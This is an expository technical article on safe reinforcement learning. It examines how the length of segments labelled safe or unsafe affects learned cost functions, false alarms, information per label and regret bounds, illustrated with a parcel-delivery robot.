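# How long should a labelled segment be in safety feedback? Locating violations against seeing context

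## What is a safety label on a segment, and what does its length change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the task is going. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. A step is one state together with the action the agent takes in it. The full sequence of steps in one run is a trajectory, and T is its length.

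Suppose a robot delivers parcels along city pavements and earns reward for reaching the door quickly. Each run lasts T = 1,000 steps. Under the robot's current policy, the violation rate p, which is the share of steps that are unsafe, is 1%, so an average run has ten unsafe steps. On an unsafe step, the robot might pass a pedestrian too fast or stray into a cycle lane. The same p can describe unsafe steps that are scattered through the run, as when the robot passes ten different people too fast for one step each, or consecutive, as when it spends ten steps in a row in a cycle lane.

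The designer could deduct something from the reward for each unsafe step, but it is hard to know how much. If the deduction is too small, the robot goes faster but has near misses, and if it is too large, the robot stays in the depot. Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning therefore measures safety separately from reward.

### Reward under a limit on cost

The standard way to do so is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it, adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost function the problem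 is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

Here π is the policy, r the reward, c the cost function, b the limit, and E an average over the runs that the policy produces. Most papers also shrink later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1. If there is no discount, and an unsafe step has a cost of 1 and any other step a cost of 0, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps. The delivery robot's expected cost is then pT = 10. If its operator tolerates two unsafe steps per run, b is 2, and the policy violates the constraint no matter how fast it delivers parcels.

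A limit on average cost can still allow very unsafe individual runs. A robot that drives faultlessly in 99 runs out of 100, and spends the entire hundredth run in traffic, also has an expected cost of 10. In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) impose a stricter requirement that, with high probability, every step from now to the end of the run is safe. They do so because a single violation in driving or healthcare can be catastrophic.

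Training needs a cost for each step. In one common method, described by Kushwaha and colleagues, the agent is trained at every step on r − λc, the reward minus the weighted cost. The weight λ rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. But a human judgement often covers many steps at once, and this mismatch causes most of the problems with segment length.

### Where the cost function comes from

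Benchmarks supply a cost function, but in other settings somebody has to write one, which *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) identifies as the difficulty. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and settle matters of judgement on which people disagree. Even a good cost function might take too much computation to evaluate in a detailed simulator.

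Context makes the right cost and tolerance harder to set. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) point out in *TraCeS* that a car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent outside the lane is easy to measure, but the measurement alone doesn't determine the cost or the tolerance, because the same deviation can be acceptable at low speed and unacceptable on a clear road at high speed. Similarly, the delivery robot can safely pass forty centimetres from a lamp-post, but that distance may be too close to a toddler.

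People can often recognise unsafe behaviour that they could not have defined beforehand. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that should not roll down the stairs, run over electrical cords or suck up its owner's possessions. These rules are hard to define in advance from the robot's sensor readings, but its owner can look at what it did and say whether it was safe. Bennett and colleagues consider such yes-or-no answers more natural for a person than giving a number. Researchers can then fit a cost function to the answers. Chirra and colleagues assume that the limit b is known and only the cost function has to be learned from feedback, while Low and colleagues assume that neither is known.

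### The safety label

A segment is a run of k consecutive steps cut from a trajectory. A safety label is a yes-or-no judgement that the segment is safe or unsafe, and it may come from a person or from a program. Chirra and colleagues tell the evaluator to call a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. In terms of a 0-or-1 cost,

$$\text{the segment is unsafe}\iff \max_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}} c(s_t,a_t)=1 .$$

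The same rule appears in multiple-instance learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with labels on groups of items. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, gives as the "standard assumption" that a bag of instances is positive if at least one instance in it is positive. In safety feedback, the segment is the bag and an unsafe step is a positive instance.

A "safe" label means that all k steps in the segment were safe, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one was unsafe. A fifty-step segment gets the same "unsafe" label whether the robot misbehaved once or throughout. Chirra and colleagues' algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), has to work out which steps led to the label so that it can turn segment labels into a cost for every step. This is the problem of credit assignment.

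The evaluator could instead count unsafe steps and object only above some number, or judge whether the segment as a whole looks acceptable. Chirra and colleagues reject both rules because they expect human evaluators to apply them inconsistently. That seems plausible, since counting requires keeping a tally, and judging the whole segment requires choosing a threshold, which may drift during a session and will differ between evaluators. The any-unsafe-step rule doesn't require evaluators to choose a threshold, although they can still disagree about whether a given step was unsafe.

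However, the evidence for this preference is indirect. Chirra and colleagues cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. That finding does not compare one yes-or-no rule with another. Chirra and colleagues' own experiments do not settle the matter either, because an automated script supplied the labels, and a script is consistent under any rule.

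Applied to a whole trajectory, the any-unsafe-step rule matches a requirement that every step be safe, but not a budget that allows some unsafe steps. If the delivery robot's limit is two unsafe steps per run, a run with one unsafe step is within the limit but still gets the label "unsafe". Low and colleagues instead treat a run as unacceptable once a hidden running total of cost passes a tolerance, and Haroon and Fleming ask whether the episode went over its budget.

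*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) scales the budget in proportion to segment length, so a segment of k steps may have a total cost of at most bk/T. When each step's cost is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to the any-unsafe-step rule whenever bk/T is below 1. For the delivery robot with b = 2 and fifty-step segments, the allowance is 0.1, so a single unsafe step exceeds it. If the operator tolerated forty unsafe steps per run, the allowance would be 2, and a segment with one unsafe step would be labelled safe. Labels from different papers can therefore mean different things even at the same segment length.

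### Labels and preferences

Much of the research on human feedback uses a different kind of judgement. A preference is a judgement that one of two segments is better than the other. Christiano and colleagues, who brought this method to large neural networks, showed raters two short film clips of the agent. The rater could choose either clip, call them equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was thrown away. The learner then fits a reward function under which the preferred clips tend to have the higher totals. In the usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that a rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

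$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{\exp R_1}{\exp R_1+\exp R_2},$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards over the steps of each segment. Credit assignment comes up here as well, because the judgement is about two sums and the learner has to divide them among steps.

A safety label records whether a clip is safe in itself, while a preference records only how it compares with another clip. Suppose one clip shows the delivery robot waiting at a kerb and another shows it rolling slowly along an empty wall. Both are harmless, but a rater who has to say which is less safe will rank one below the other. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that, in work on language models, a cost model trained on comparisons can give a harmless answer a high cost merely because it was paired with a safer one. Allowing ties, as Christiano and colleagues did, reduces these forced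 rankings, but a tie doesn't show whether both clips are harmless or equally dangerous.

Safety labels don't show how serious a violation is. The robot that brushes a shopping bag and the robot that knocks down a child both get "unsafe", and only a comparison ranks one above the other. Comparisons also help with consistency, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A judgement on a single item has no built-in reference point, so consistency depends entirely on the labeller, whereas in a comparison each item is a reference point for the other.

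Some methods collect both preferences and labels. Gong and colleagues collect a preference about reward and a label about safety for the same segments, because the two can conflict. For example, a short cut through the cycle lane may be the better delivery but unsafe. Haroon and Fleming ask which of two clips is safer, and occasionally ask yes-or-no questions about whole episodes.

### Segment length and viewing window

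Labels on single steps and labels on whole trajectories are the two ends of one scale. Bennett and colleagues work at the k = 1 end, where the labeller judges one action in one state. Low and colleagues work mostly at or near the other end, with one verdict on a full run or a few verdicts along the way. Du and Mannor (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, cover the whole range with one model, though for reward rather than safety. They divide an episode into m segments, and the agent gets feedback only at the end of each. If the segments are equal in length, each has k = T/m steps. The delivery robot's run can be split into 1,000 segments of one step, 20 of fifty steps, or a single segment of 1,000.

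Shortening a segment narrows down which steps contain a violation, so an "unsafe" label covers fewer harmless steps. But the same run then needs more labels, and the labeller may see too little of the surrounding behaviour to recognise a hazard.

How much context a labeller has depends on the viewing window, the stretch of behaviour they see before judging, which can differ from the segment they label. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the window and the segment were the same, since labellers saw and compared clips of one to two seconds. Chirra and colleagues separate the two by first showing the labeller the entire trajectory, then dividing it into segments of length k and collecting a label for each. The survey of human feedback describes a related compromise by Guan and colleagues (2021), who ask about single steps but group the questions by episode so that the labeller can see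 the surrounding context.

Suppose one person watches all 1,000 steps of the delivery robot's run and then labels it in twenty equal segments, while another labels the same segments as separate clips in shuffled order. The segment length is 50 steps for both. At step 600 the robot is standing still in front of a door. The first person saw it stop there at step 200 and has since seen people trying to get out. The second sees only a parked robot and has no reason to object.

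Strictly, therefore, a short segment deprives a labeller of context only if the viewing window is also short. A labeller can recover some of that context by watching more than they mark, though this takes more time. A script that reads the simulator's cost function doesn't need the context, and labels one step as accurately as a thousand. Experiments with scripted labels can therefore measure how well a method finds the unsafe steps at each segment length, but they leave out the mistakes people would make for lack of context, which are the main reason to want a longer view.

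## How does a longer segment spread blame over safe states?

RLSF, the algorithm of Chirra and colleagues, gives every step in a segment the segment's label, then effectively counts how often each state appears in safe and unsafe segments. If a state appears mostly in unsafe segments, the learned cost function treats it as unsafe. Longer segments are more likely to contain a violation, so more of the safe states end up mostly in unsafe segments and are treated as unsafe too. Later work, such as Low and colleagues' TraCeS, includes comparisons with RLSF, and RLSF's mathematics is simple enough to work out where these errors begin.

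RLSF alternates between two stages. In the first, the current policy produces some runs and an evaluator labels segments from them. In the second, the algorithm fits a cost function to the labels collected so far and improves the policy against that cost. Segment length matters when fitting the cost function, which gives a value to each pair of state and action (called a "state" below). The same state can occur in many segments with different labels.

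### The probability that a whole segment is safe

RLSF trains a neural network to estimate q(s,a), the probability that a state is safe. Under the any-unsafe-step rule, the estimated probability that the whole segment is safe is a product:

$$Q=\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{segment}} q(s_t,a_t).$$

If the network gives each of fifty steps a 99% chance of being safe, the segment's chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

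The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which looks for the estimates that make the observed labels most probable. The loss to minimize is

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log Q=-\sum_t \log q(s_t,a_t) & \text{if the segment is safe,}\\[4pt] -\log(1-Q) & \text{if the segment is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

For a safe segment, the loss splits into one term per step, and each term pushes one estimate up. For an unsafe segment it doesn't split, because the label is about all the steps jointly. The amount by which an unsafe label pushes down the estimate for step i depends on the gradient

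$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q_i}\big[-\log(1-Q)\big]=\frac{Q/q_i}{1-Q}.$$

An untrained network gives every step a probability of around one half of being safe. Q is then about 0.001 for ten steps and about 10⁻¹⁵ for fifty. At around 150 steps, Q is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores it as zero. The gradient shrinks with Q. The network already predicts "unsafe" for the segment with near certainty, so an "unsafe" label leads to almost no correction, even though the network's estimates don't distinguish one step from another.

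The opposite problem arises when all the estimates are close to 1. Then 1 − Q is close to zero, and dividing by it makes the gradient very large. Chirra and colleagues trained on this loss for a few steps with one label per trajectory, and found that the gradients started large and then quickly vanished or exploded. They concluded that direct training was infeasible.

A similar problem arose in speech recognition. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained networks to locate phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, from labels that recorded only whether a phoneme occurred somewhere in an utterance. One network used the product rule, with a phoneme in place of a violation. In an utterance of 130 frames, it gave one vowel a probability of about 0.02 in every frame, so no frame stood out. The probability for the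 whole utterance was still 1 − 0.98¹³⁰, or about 0.93, which was nearly right and left training little to correct. This network's phoneme error rate stayed above 90%, compared with about 41% for a network that used only the highest frame probability.

The product also treats neighbouring frames as independent, although a sound usually lasts for several frames. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the second network wrongly detected a phoneme across seven frames. Its loss for the mistake was about 15.5, but the product rule would have counted the mistake seven times, for a loss of at least 48. A network trained with the product therefore learns to keep all its frame probabilities low. The same could happen with a robot that stays in a cycle lane for seven steps.

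Still, "infeasible" is too strong, because Low and colleagues fit a product of this kind directly on tasks of up to 1,000 steps. They add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and they keep the logarithm for each step from falling below −7, a probability of about 0.001. Safe segments also help by raising the estimates for the states they contain. If those states also occur in an unsafe segment, that segment's Q rises until its label has some effect. When nearly every segment is unsafe, there is little to raise the estimates, and using logarithms with a floor doesn't fix that.

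### Copying the label to every step

Chirra and colleagues avoid the product by changing the loss for unsafe segments. They replace 1 − ∏q, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, with ∏(1 − q), the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm of the new expression splits into a sum:

$$L_{\text{sur}}=\begin{cases}-\sum_t \log q(s_t,a_t) & \text{if the segment is safe,}\\[4pt] -\sum_t \log\big(1-q(s_t,a_t)\big) & \text{if the segment is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

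This surrogate loss is the loss for an ordinary classifier trained on single steps, with each segment's label copied to all of its steps. In practice, RLSF splits the segments into steps, stores each step with its copied label, and trains the network on random batches. The gradients stay stable however long the segments are.

Most of the copied "unsafe" labels may be false. If the delivery robot passes one pedestrian too fast in a fifty-step segment, RLSF marks the other 49 steps unsafe too. In a talk on the method, Chirra and colleagues explain that the network can still learn because safe states receive both labels over time, while unsafe states only receive "unsafe".

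They also prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss. "Every step is unsafe" is a special case of "at least one step is unsafe", so it can't be more probable, and a lower probability means a higher loss. Lowering the surrogate loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the likelihood loss.

The surrogate loss can be far higher than the likelihood loss it bounds, though. If a cost function gives each of the 49 safe steps in the same fifty-step segment a 99% chance of being safe, and the unsafe step a 1% chance, its estimates are close to the truth and the likelihood loss is only 0.006. The surrogate loss is about 226, nearly all of it from the 49 steps that the function got right. The surrogate therefore pulls the estimates for all fifty steps towards "unsafe" instead of rewarding the function for finding the one bad step. It relies on other segments, labelled "safe",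 to pull the estimates for the harmless steps back.

The balance between these two pulls has a simple formula. Suppose a state occurs g times in safe segments and u times in unsafe ones. It contributes −g log q − u log(1 − q) to the total loss, which is smallest at

$$q_*=\frac{g}{g+u}.$$

The best estimate is therefore the number of safe occurrences divided by all occurrences. RLSF converts this estimate to a cost of 0 or 1 with a threshold of one half, so a state has a cost of 1 if u is greater than g and 0 otherwise. If the robot passes a lamp-post fifty times, and thirty of those passes lie in safe segments, q is 0.6 and passing the lamp-post has a cost of 0. If only twenty do, q is 0.4 and passing it counts as a violation. The robot behaves the same way at the lamp-post in both cases, and the cost differs only because of what else happened in those segments.

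Exact counts make sense only when states recur exactly. States rarely do so in a continuous environment, so the network in effect averages over similar states, which adds further errors.

### Errors in one direction

If the labels are correct, an unsafe state can never appear in a safe segment. Its g is zero, so q is zero and the learned cost is always 1. A safe state can appear in either kind of segment, and RLSF gets it wrong when most of its occurrences are in unsafe ones. All the errors are therefore false alarms. Chirra and colleagues state this as a result about bias. For any fixed policy π, with c\* as the learned cost and c as the true one,

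$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_*\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{visits to safe states with }u>g\big]\ \ge 0 .$$

(They also discount later steps, which doesn't affect the argument.)

A related effect occurs when a learner has some examples known to be safe and others that are unlabelled. *DexDICE* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, notes that a classifier which treats the unlabelled examples as negatives will overestimate the negative class. The steps of an unsafe segment are much like these unlabelled examples.

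Only k = 1 guarantees no false alarms, because each state then gets its own label. Even at k = 2, a safe state that nearly always comes directly before a violation may share a segment with it more than half the time.

In their talk, Chirra and colleagues say the method assumes that every safe state receives a "safe" label at least once. That assumption is too weak for their own rule, since a safe state with one "safe" label and nine "unsafe" ones has q = 0.1 and gets a cost of 1. If the labels were perfect, a single "safe" label would prove that a state was safe, and one could clear every state that had ever appeared in a safe segment. But then one mistaken label would be enough to clear a dangerous state. The cut at one half gives up some of the information in the labels but tolerates occasional mistakes.

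Sometimes no rule can identify the positive items from group labels alone. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (Sabato and Tishby, 2011) gives the example of a collection in which every group contains both a positive and a negative item. Every group is then labelled positive, so the labels can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of item. The same would be true for the delivery robot if every segment included a stretch of cycle lane.

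Comparisons between clips also leave it unclear which steps are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming trained a function to predict which of two clips was safer. It ranked whole trajectories reliably, but its values for single steps were less stable. The overlap in the top one per cent of steps ranged from 39% to 92% across tasks and training runs.

### Does a low learned cost mean that a policy is safe?

Because the learned cost is never too low, Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. This is useful for safety because errors in the learned cost then reduce reward instead of causing accidents. The conclusion follows directly from the bias result and needs the same assumptions.

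The labels have to be correct. Suppose the clips are too short to show that the robot is blocking a door. If more than half of the instances of blocking are labelled "safe", blocking the door has a learned cost of 0, so a policy's learned cost can be lower than its true cost.

The labels also have to cover every state, because q is zero divided by zero for a state that has never appeared in the feedback. The network will still output a number for that state, which depends on how it extrapolates from other states. RLSF reduces this problem by sending the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states, and it stops requesting labels when no new states appear. But each time the policy improves, it may visit new states before anyone has labelled them. The result also assumes that training finds the best possible estimates, which a real network only approximates.

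The guarantee may be of little use even when it holds. A cost function that gives every state a cost of 1 would satisfy it, because no policy could pass unless the limit happened to be generous. The delivery robot's learned cost would be 1,000 per run, against a limit of 2, whatever it did.

In Low and colleagues' comparison, where the cost limit was 25, RLSF's average true cost was below 6 on five of eight tasks and 33.8 on one task with a circling car. The labels recorded whether the total cost so far had passed the limit, so segments with a few unsafe steps could still count as safe. This violated the assumptions behind RLSF's guarantee, so the figures don't test the guarantee, and the low ones can't simply be read as the effect of the bias.

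Chirra and colleagues also suggest a way to recover some of the lost reward. If the bias were known, one could raise the limit by the same amount and keep the guarantee. Since it isn't known, they add a constant to the limit. Larger constants gave better performance in the one environment where they tried this, but the guarantee holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias. The bias depends on which safe states the policy visits, so a constant that is safe early in training may be too large later.

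### How long is too long?

Chirra and colleagues prove that the false alarms exist but do not calculate the segment length at which they begin to dominate. The illustrative calculation below is not from their paper. It uses the delivery robot, whose violation rate p is 1%, and assumes that each step is unsafe independently of the others.

All k steps of a segment are safe with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the share of segments labelled unsafe is

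$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A safe state is in an unsafe segment when at least one of the other k − 1 steps in that segment is unsafe. This happens for a share 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ of the state's occurrences, and the rule misclassifies the state when that share is more than one half.

| Segment length k | Unsafe segments | Safe state's occurrences in unsafe segments | Truly unsafe steps among those marked unsafe |
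|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 39% | 2.5% |
| 70 | 51% | just over 50% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% | 1.0% |

A typical safe state is on the right side of the cut at k = 69 and on the wrong side at k = 70. Under this model the change is abrupt. At 69 steps, with enough labels, the learned cost function is correct everywhere, and at 70 it calls everything unsafe. For other violation rates, the limit is roughly

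$$k\approx 1+\frac{0.69}{p},$$

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Halving the violation rate roughly doubles the usable length.

The last column of the table shows that the labels become very imprecise well before that point. With fifty-step segments, only one in forty of the steps marked unsafe is a real violation. RLSF can still work because the false labels are spread over many safe states, each of which also gets "safe" labels in other segments.

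Chirra and colleagues expect false alarms to become less common with more data or shorter segments. Shorter segments do help, but more data helps only when k is below the limit. Above it, more labels from the same policy make the error more likely. If a safe state has occurred in twenty labelled segments, the chance that more than half of them are unsafe is 24% with k = 60 and 58% with k = 80. If it has occurred in a thousand, the chance falls below 0.1% with k = 60 but rises above 99% with k = 80.

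The limit of 70 comes from RLSF's cut at one half, but labels on longer segments still hold information. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) showed that learning from labelled groups can be reduced to learning from single items with one-sided random label noise. Sabato and Tishby state this result for groups whose items are independent. For the robot, the noise is the "unsafe" labels on safe steps. With k = 100, a safe state still gets a "safe" label 37% of the time and an unsafe state never does, so a cut at 20% would separate them, given enough labels.

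Placing the cut requires knowing roughly how common violations are, and the argument assumes that the items in a group are independent. Sabato and Tishby consider that assumption very limiting because the items in a real group are usually related, as consecutive steps in a robot's run certainly are.

### Scattered and clustered violations

Assuming that violations are independent overstates the blame on the average safe state when violations cluster. Suppose that the robot's ten unsafe steps all occur in a single stay in the cycle lane, at a random time in each run. The violation rate is still 1%, but a segment of k steps now overlaps the stay with a probability of about (k + 9)/1,000. For 100-step segments this is 11%, compared with 63% when the violations are scattered. The typical safe state is misclassified as unsafe only when k reaches around 500.

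Violations can also cluster in particular runs. A robot that is unsafe at every step of every hundredth run, and safe in all other runs, has the same violation rate. Its evaluator could label entire runs without false alarms, because no run contains both safe and unsafe steps.

The number of separate violations therefore limits segment length more than the number of unsafe steps does. This helps explain why Chirra and colleagues advise using shorter segments when runs are long and violations sparse, even though the formula allows a larger k when p is low. In their obstacle-avoidance tasks, the agent touches small objects very briefly at different points in a 1,000-step run. These contacts are numerous and spread out enough that a label on the whole run would nearly always be "unsafe".

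States that come shortly before a violation are blamed more often than the average state. Suppose the robot always rolls down a certain ramp five steps before it enters the cycle lane, and never uses that ramp otherwise. If segment boundaries fall at random, two steps that are j steps apart share a segment of length k with probability 1 − j/k, for k larger than j. For the ramp, this probability exceeds one half once k reaches 11. At that length, RLSF already classifies the ramp as unsafe, though it still classifies the rest of the pavement as safe.

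The robot would be less likely to learn a cost for the ramp if it also used the ramp for harmless trips. If half of its trips down the ramp led to an ordinary crossing with no violation nearby, at most half of the ramp's occurrences would be in unsafe segments, and the ramp's cost would be 0 at any segment length. The safe states most likely to get a cost are those that occur almost only near violations. Emergency braking may be one of them, since a robot brakes hard mainly when something is already going wrong. Learning a cost for braking could discourage the robot from braking when it should.

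### Why an unsafe policy needs short segments

Policies usually start out less safe than the delivery robot. If violations are independent and 10% of steps are unsafe, a typical safe state is classified as unsafe once k reaches 8. If 30% are unsafe, this happens at k = 3. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels in a driving simulator because a randomly initialized policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to label every long segment unsafe.

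As the policy improves, p falls and longer segments become usable, but a budget that tolerates violations limits how far this can go. Once the delivery robot reaches its allowance of two unsafe steps per run, training doesn't reduce the number further. Its violation rate stays near 0.2%, and with scattered violations the cut fails for segments of 348 steps or more. One of Chirra and colleagues' obstacle tasks allows a cost of 40 in 1,000 steps, which is a violation rate of 4%. A policy that used the whole allowance on scattered contacts would need segments shorter than 18 steps, however long it trained.

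Labels from early in training can also delay the correction of the estimates. Suppose the evaluator uses fifty-step segments from the start, while 10% of steps are unsafe, and a safe state occurs 1,000 times. About 994 of those occurrences get an "unsafe" label. If the violation rate then drops to 0.1%, only about 5% of new occurrences get that label, but the state must occur roughly 1,100 more times before most of its labels are "safe".

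Chirra and colleagues point out that when the learned cost of a region is too high, the policy avoids the region and so collects no feedback that could correct the error. When the cost is too low, the policy goes there and the evaluator's labels correct it. Discarding old labels didn't solve the problem. When they kept only about the last two rounds of feedback, the policy became more conservative. They suspect that the cost function lost what it had learned about which regions were unsafe, while the policy's avoidance kept new corrections from coming in.

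## How much can a learner get from one label on a long segment?

RLSF's limit of 70 steps comes from how it uses labels. A better method might learn more from the same labels, but no method can extract more information than they contain, and that amount depends strongly on segment length.

### The information in one label

Information theory measures the average information in an answer by its entropy, in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and almost nothing if one of them is nearly certain beforehand. If s is the probability that a segment is safe, the entropy of its label is

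$$H=-s\log_2 s-(1-s)\log_2(1-s).$$

For the delivery robot, s is 0.99ᵏ if its unsafe steps are independent. The figures below are illustrative calculations from this formula, not experimental results.

| Segment length k | Bits per label | Bits per 1,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 81 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 19 |
| 69 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.1 |

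When 1% of steps are violations, the label on a single step is nearly always "safe" and the label on 500 steps is "unsafe" 99.3% of the time, so a learner gets little information from either. A label is most informative at 69 steps, where "safe" and "unsafe" are about equally likely. For a violation rate of p per step, the most informative length is roughly 0.69/p.

Shorter segments always give more information per step watched. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) proves that, for independent items, a group's label has less entropy than its items' labels taken together. Fifty single-step labels on the robot carry 4.0 bits in total, but one label covering all fifty steps carries 0.97 bits.

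The best length therefore depends on whether the evaluator's labels or viewing time is limited. If they can give only 100 labels but can watch any number of steps, 69-step segments provide up to 100 bits, while single steps provide only 8. If they can watch only 1,000 steps but can give any number of labels, single steps provide 81 bits, while 69-step segments provide 14.

Sabato, Srebro and Tishby (2010), in *Reducing Label Complexity by Learning From Bags*, study the case where labels are the main constraint. Their learner groups examples into bags, gets one label for whether each bag contains a positive example, and uses these labels to learn to classify single examples. They show how to choose the bag size from the parameters of the problem. They also prove that learning from bags greatly reduces the number of labels needed when one class is much rarer than the other, as unsafe steps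 are for the delivery robot.

However, a label's entropy is only an upper bound on how much a learner can get from it. Labels chosen by coin toss would each have a full bit of entropy but carry no information about safety. Even when the labels are correct, RLSF has trouble using the most informative ones. At 69 steps, a safe state gets almost as many "unsafe" labels as "safe" ones, so RLSF would need a very large number of labels to place the state on the right side of its cut.

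The most informative segments are longer when violations cluster. If the robot's ten unsafe steps form a single stay in the cycle lane, a segment of about 490 steps has an even chance of overlapping it, and a label on 500 steps carries almost one bit instead of 0.06. But labels from the same run then share information. For example, once the evaluator has labelled the first half of the run, a label on the second half adds very little, because the stay is nearly always in only one half.

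### Yes-or-no signals and sums

Entropy doesn't show how quickly an agent learns to act well. Du and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, prove bounds on this for reward. Their agent runs N episodes of T steps, each cut into m equal segments of k = T/m steps, and every step has a reward between −r_max and r_max. They compare two kinds of feedback. With yes-or-no feedback, the agent gets a thumbs-up after a segment with probability

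$$\mu(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}},$$

where R is the segment's total reward. This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep around R = 0 and flat at both ends. With sum feedback, the agent receives R itself, plus some random noise from each step.

Their measure of performance is regret, the total reward that the agent loses over the N episodes because it didn't follow the best policy from the start. For yes-or-no feedback, their algorithm fits a reward function to the past signals, adds random noise that is larger where the estimate is less certain, and follows the policy that would be best under the result. The noise leads it to try actions about which it has little evidence. With high probability, its regret is at most

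$$e^{\,k r_{\max}/2}\cdot\sqrt{N}\cdot(\text{smaller factors}),$$

where the smaller factors are polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, or logarithmic in N. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the exponential. For any constant c between 0 and ½, there are problems with S states and A actions on which every algorithm has a regret of at least the order of

$$e^{(1/2-c)\,k r_{\max}}\sqrt{S A\,m N},$$

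once N is large enough. With r_max = 0.5, each extra step in a segment multiplies the exponential factor in the upper bound by about 1.28.

The exponential comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose the best policy earns 0.5 at every step and a slightly worse one earns 0.45. On two-step segments, their totals are 1 and 0.9, and they get a thumbs-up 73% and 71% of the time, so a few thousand signals are enough to tell them apart. On fifty-step segments, their totals are 25 and 22.5. Even the worse policy gets a thumbs-down about once in six billion segments, so in practice the two policies get identical signals.

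Longer segments also have an advantage in this model, because small differences between steps add up before the sigmoid flattens them. The proof of the lower bound contains an expression for how well the signals distinguish two such policies. When the policies differ only slightly, it is largest per signal at k of about 2.4/r_max and largest per episode at k of about 1.5/r_max. With r_max = 0.5, these lengths are about five and three steps, so single steps are not best by either measure. Here too, the best length is greater when labels are scarce than when viewing time is. The exponential loss outweighs the advantage of longer segments only beyond these lengths.

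Du and colleagues tested the yes-or-no version on a small problem with nine states, five actions, 100-step episodes and r_max = 0.5. Apart from the starting state, half the states had a reward of 0.5 and half had −0.5. One action led to a good state 90% of the time, and each of the other four did so 10% of the time. They varied m, the number of segments, from 1 to 100, with 20 runs of 30,000 episodes at each setting. Regret fell rapidly as m increased, especially from 1 to 20.

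This is because a policy that picks actions at random has an average total of about −24 per episode. With one signal per episode, it would very probably not get a single thumbs-up in all 30,000 episodes, but with five-step segments it would get one about 27% of the time.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than its exponential form. The exponential factor in the upper bound rises from 3.5 for five-step segments to about 70 billion for whole episodes. But the best and worst policies differ by only about 80 per episode, so regret can't exceed roughly 2.4 million over the whole experiment. The lower bound isn't a practical guide for whole episodes either, because with one signal per episode and a problem of this size, it applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes.

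The exponential is also a worst case, because it requires segments whose totals are far from zero. If good and bad steps roughly cancel out, the total stays near zero, on the steep part of the curve, even in a long segment.

With sum feedback, segment length hardly matters. The upper bound on regret is of order SA√(TN) for large N, and the lower bound is √(SATN). The number of segments appears only inside a logarithm in the upper bound and not at all in the lower one. To see why, suppose the noise at each step has a variance of 1. A single report on an episode of T steps then has a variance of T. Reports on m segments of k steps have a variance of k each, so their sum has a variance of mk, which is also T. The agent's performance depends only on expected totals, so the extra reports from shorter segments help little. In a smaller test with three states and 1,000 episodes, Du and colleagues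 found that regret rose only slightly with segment length.

Similarly, in the robot example, a yes-or-no label on 500 steps carries 0.06 bits, while an exact count of the unsafe steps would carry about 3.2 bits. Chirra and colleagues had practical reasons not to ask people for counts, but the yes-or-no rule loses most of the information in a long segment.

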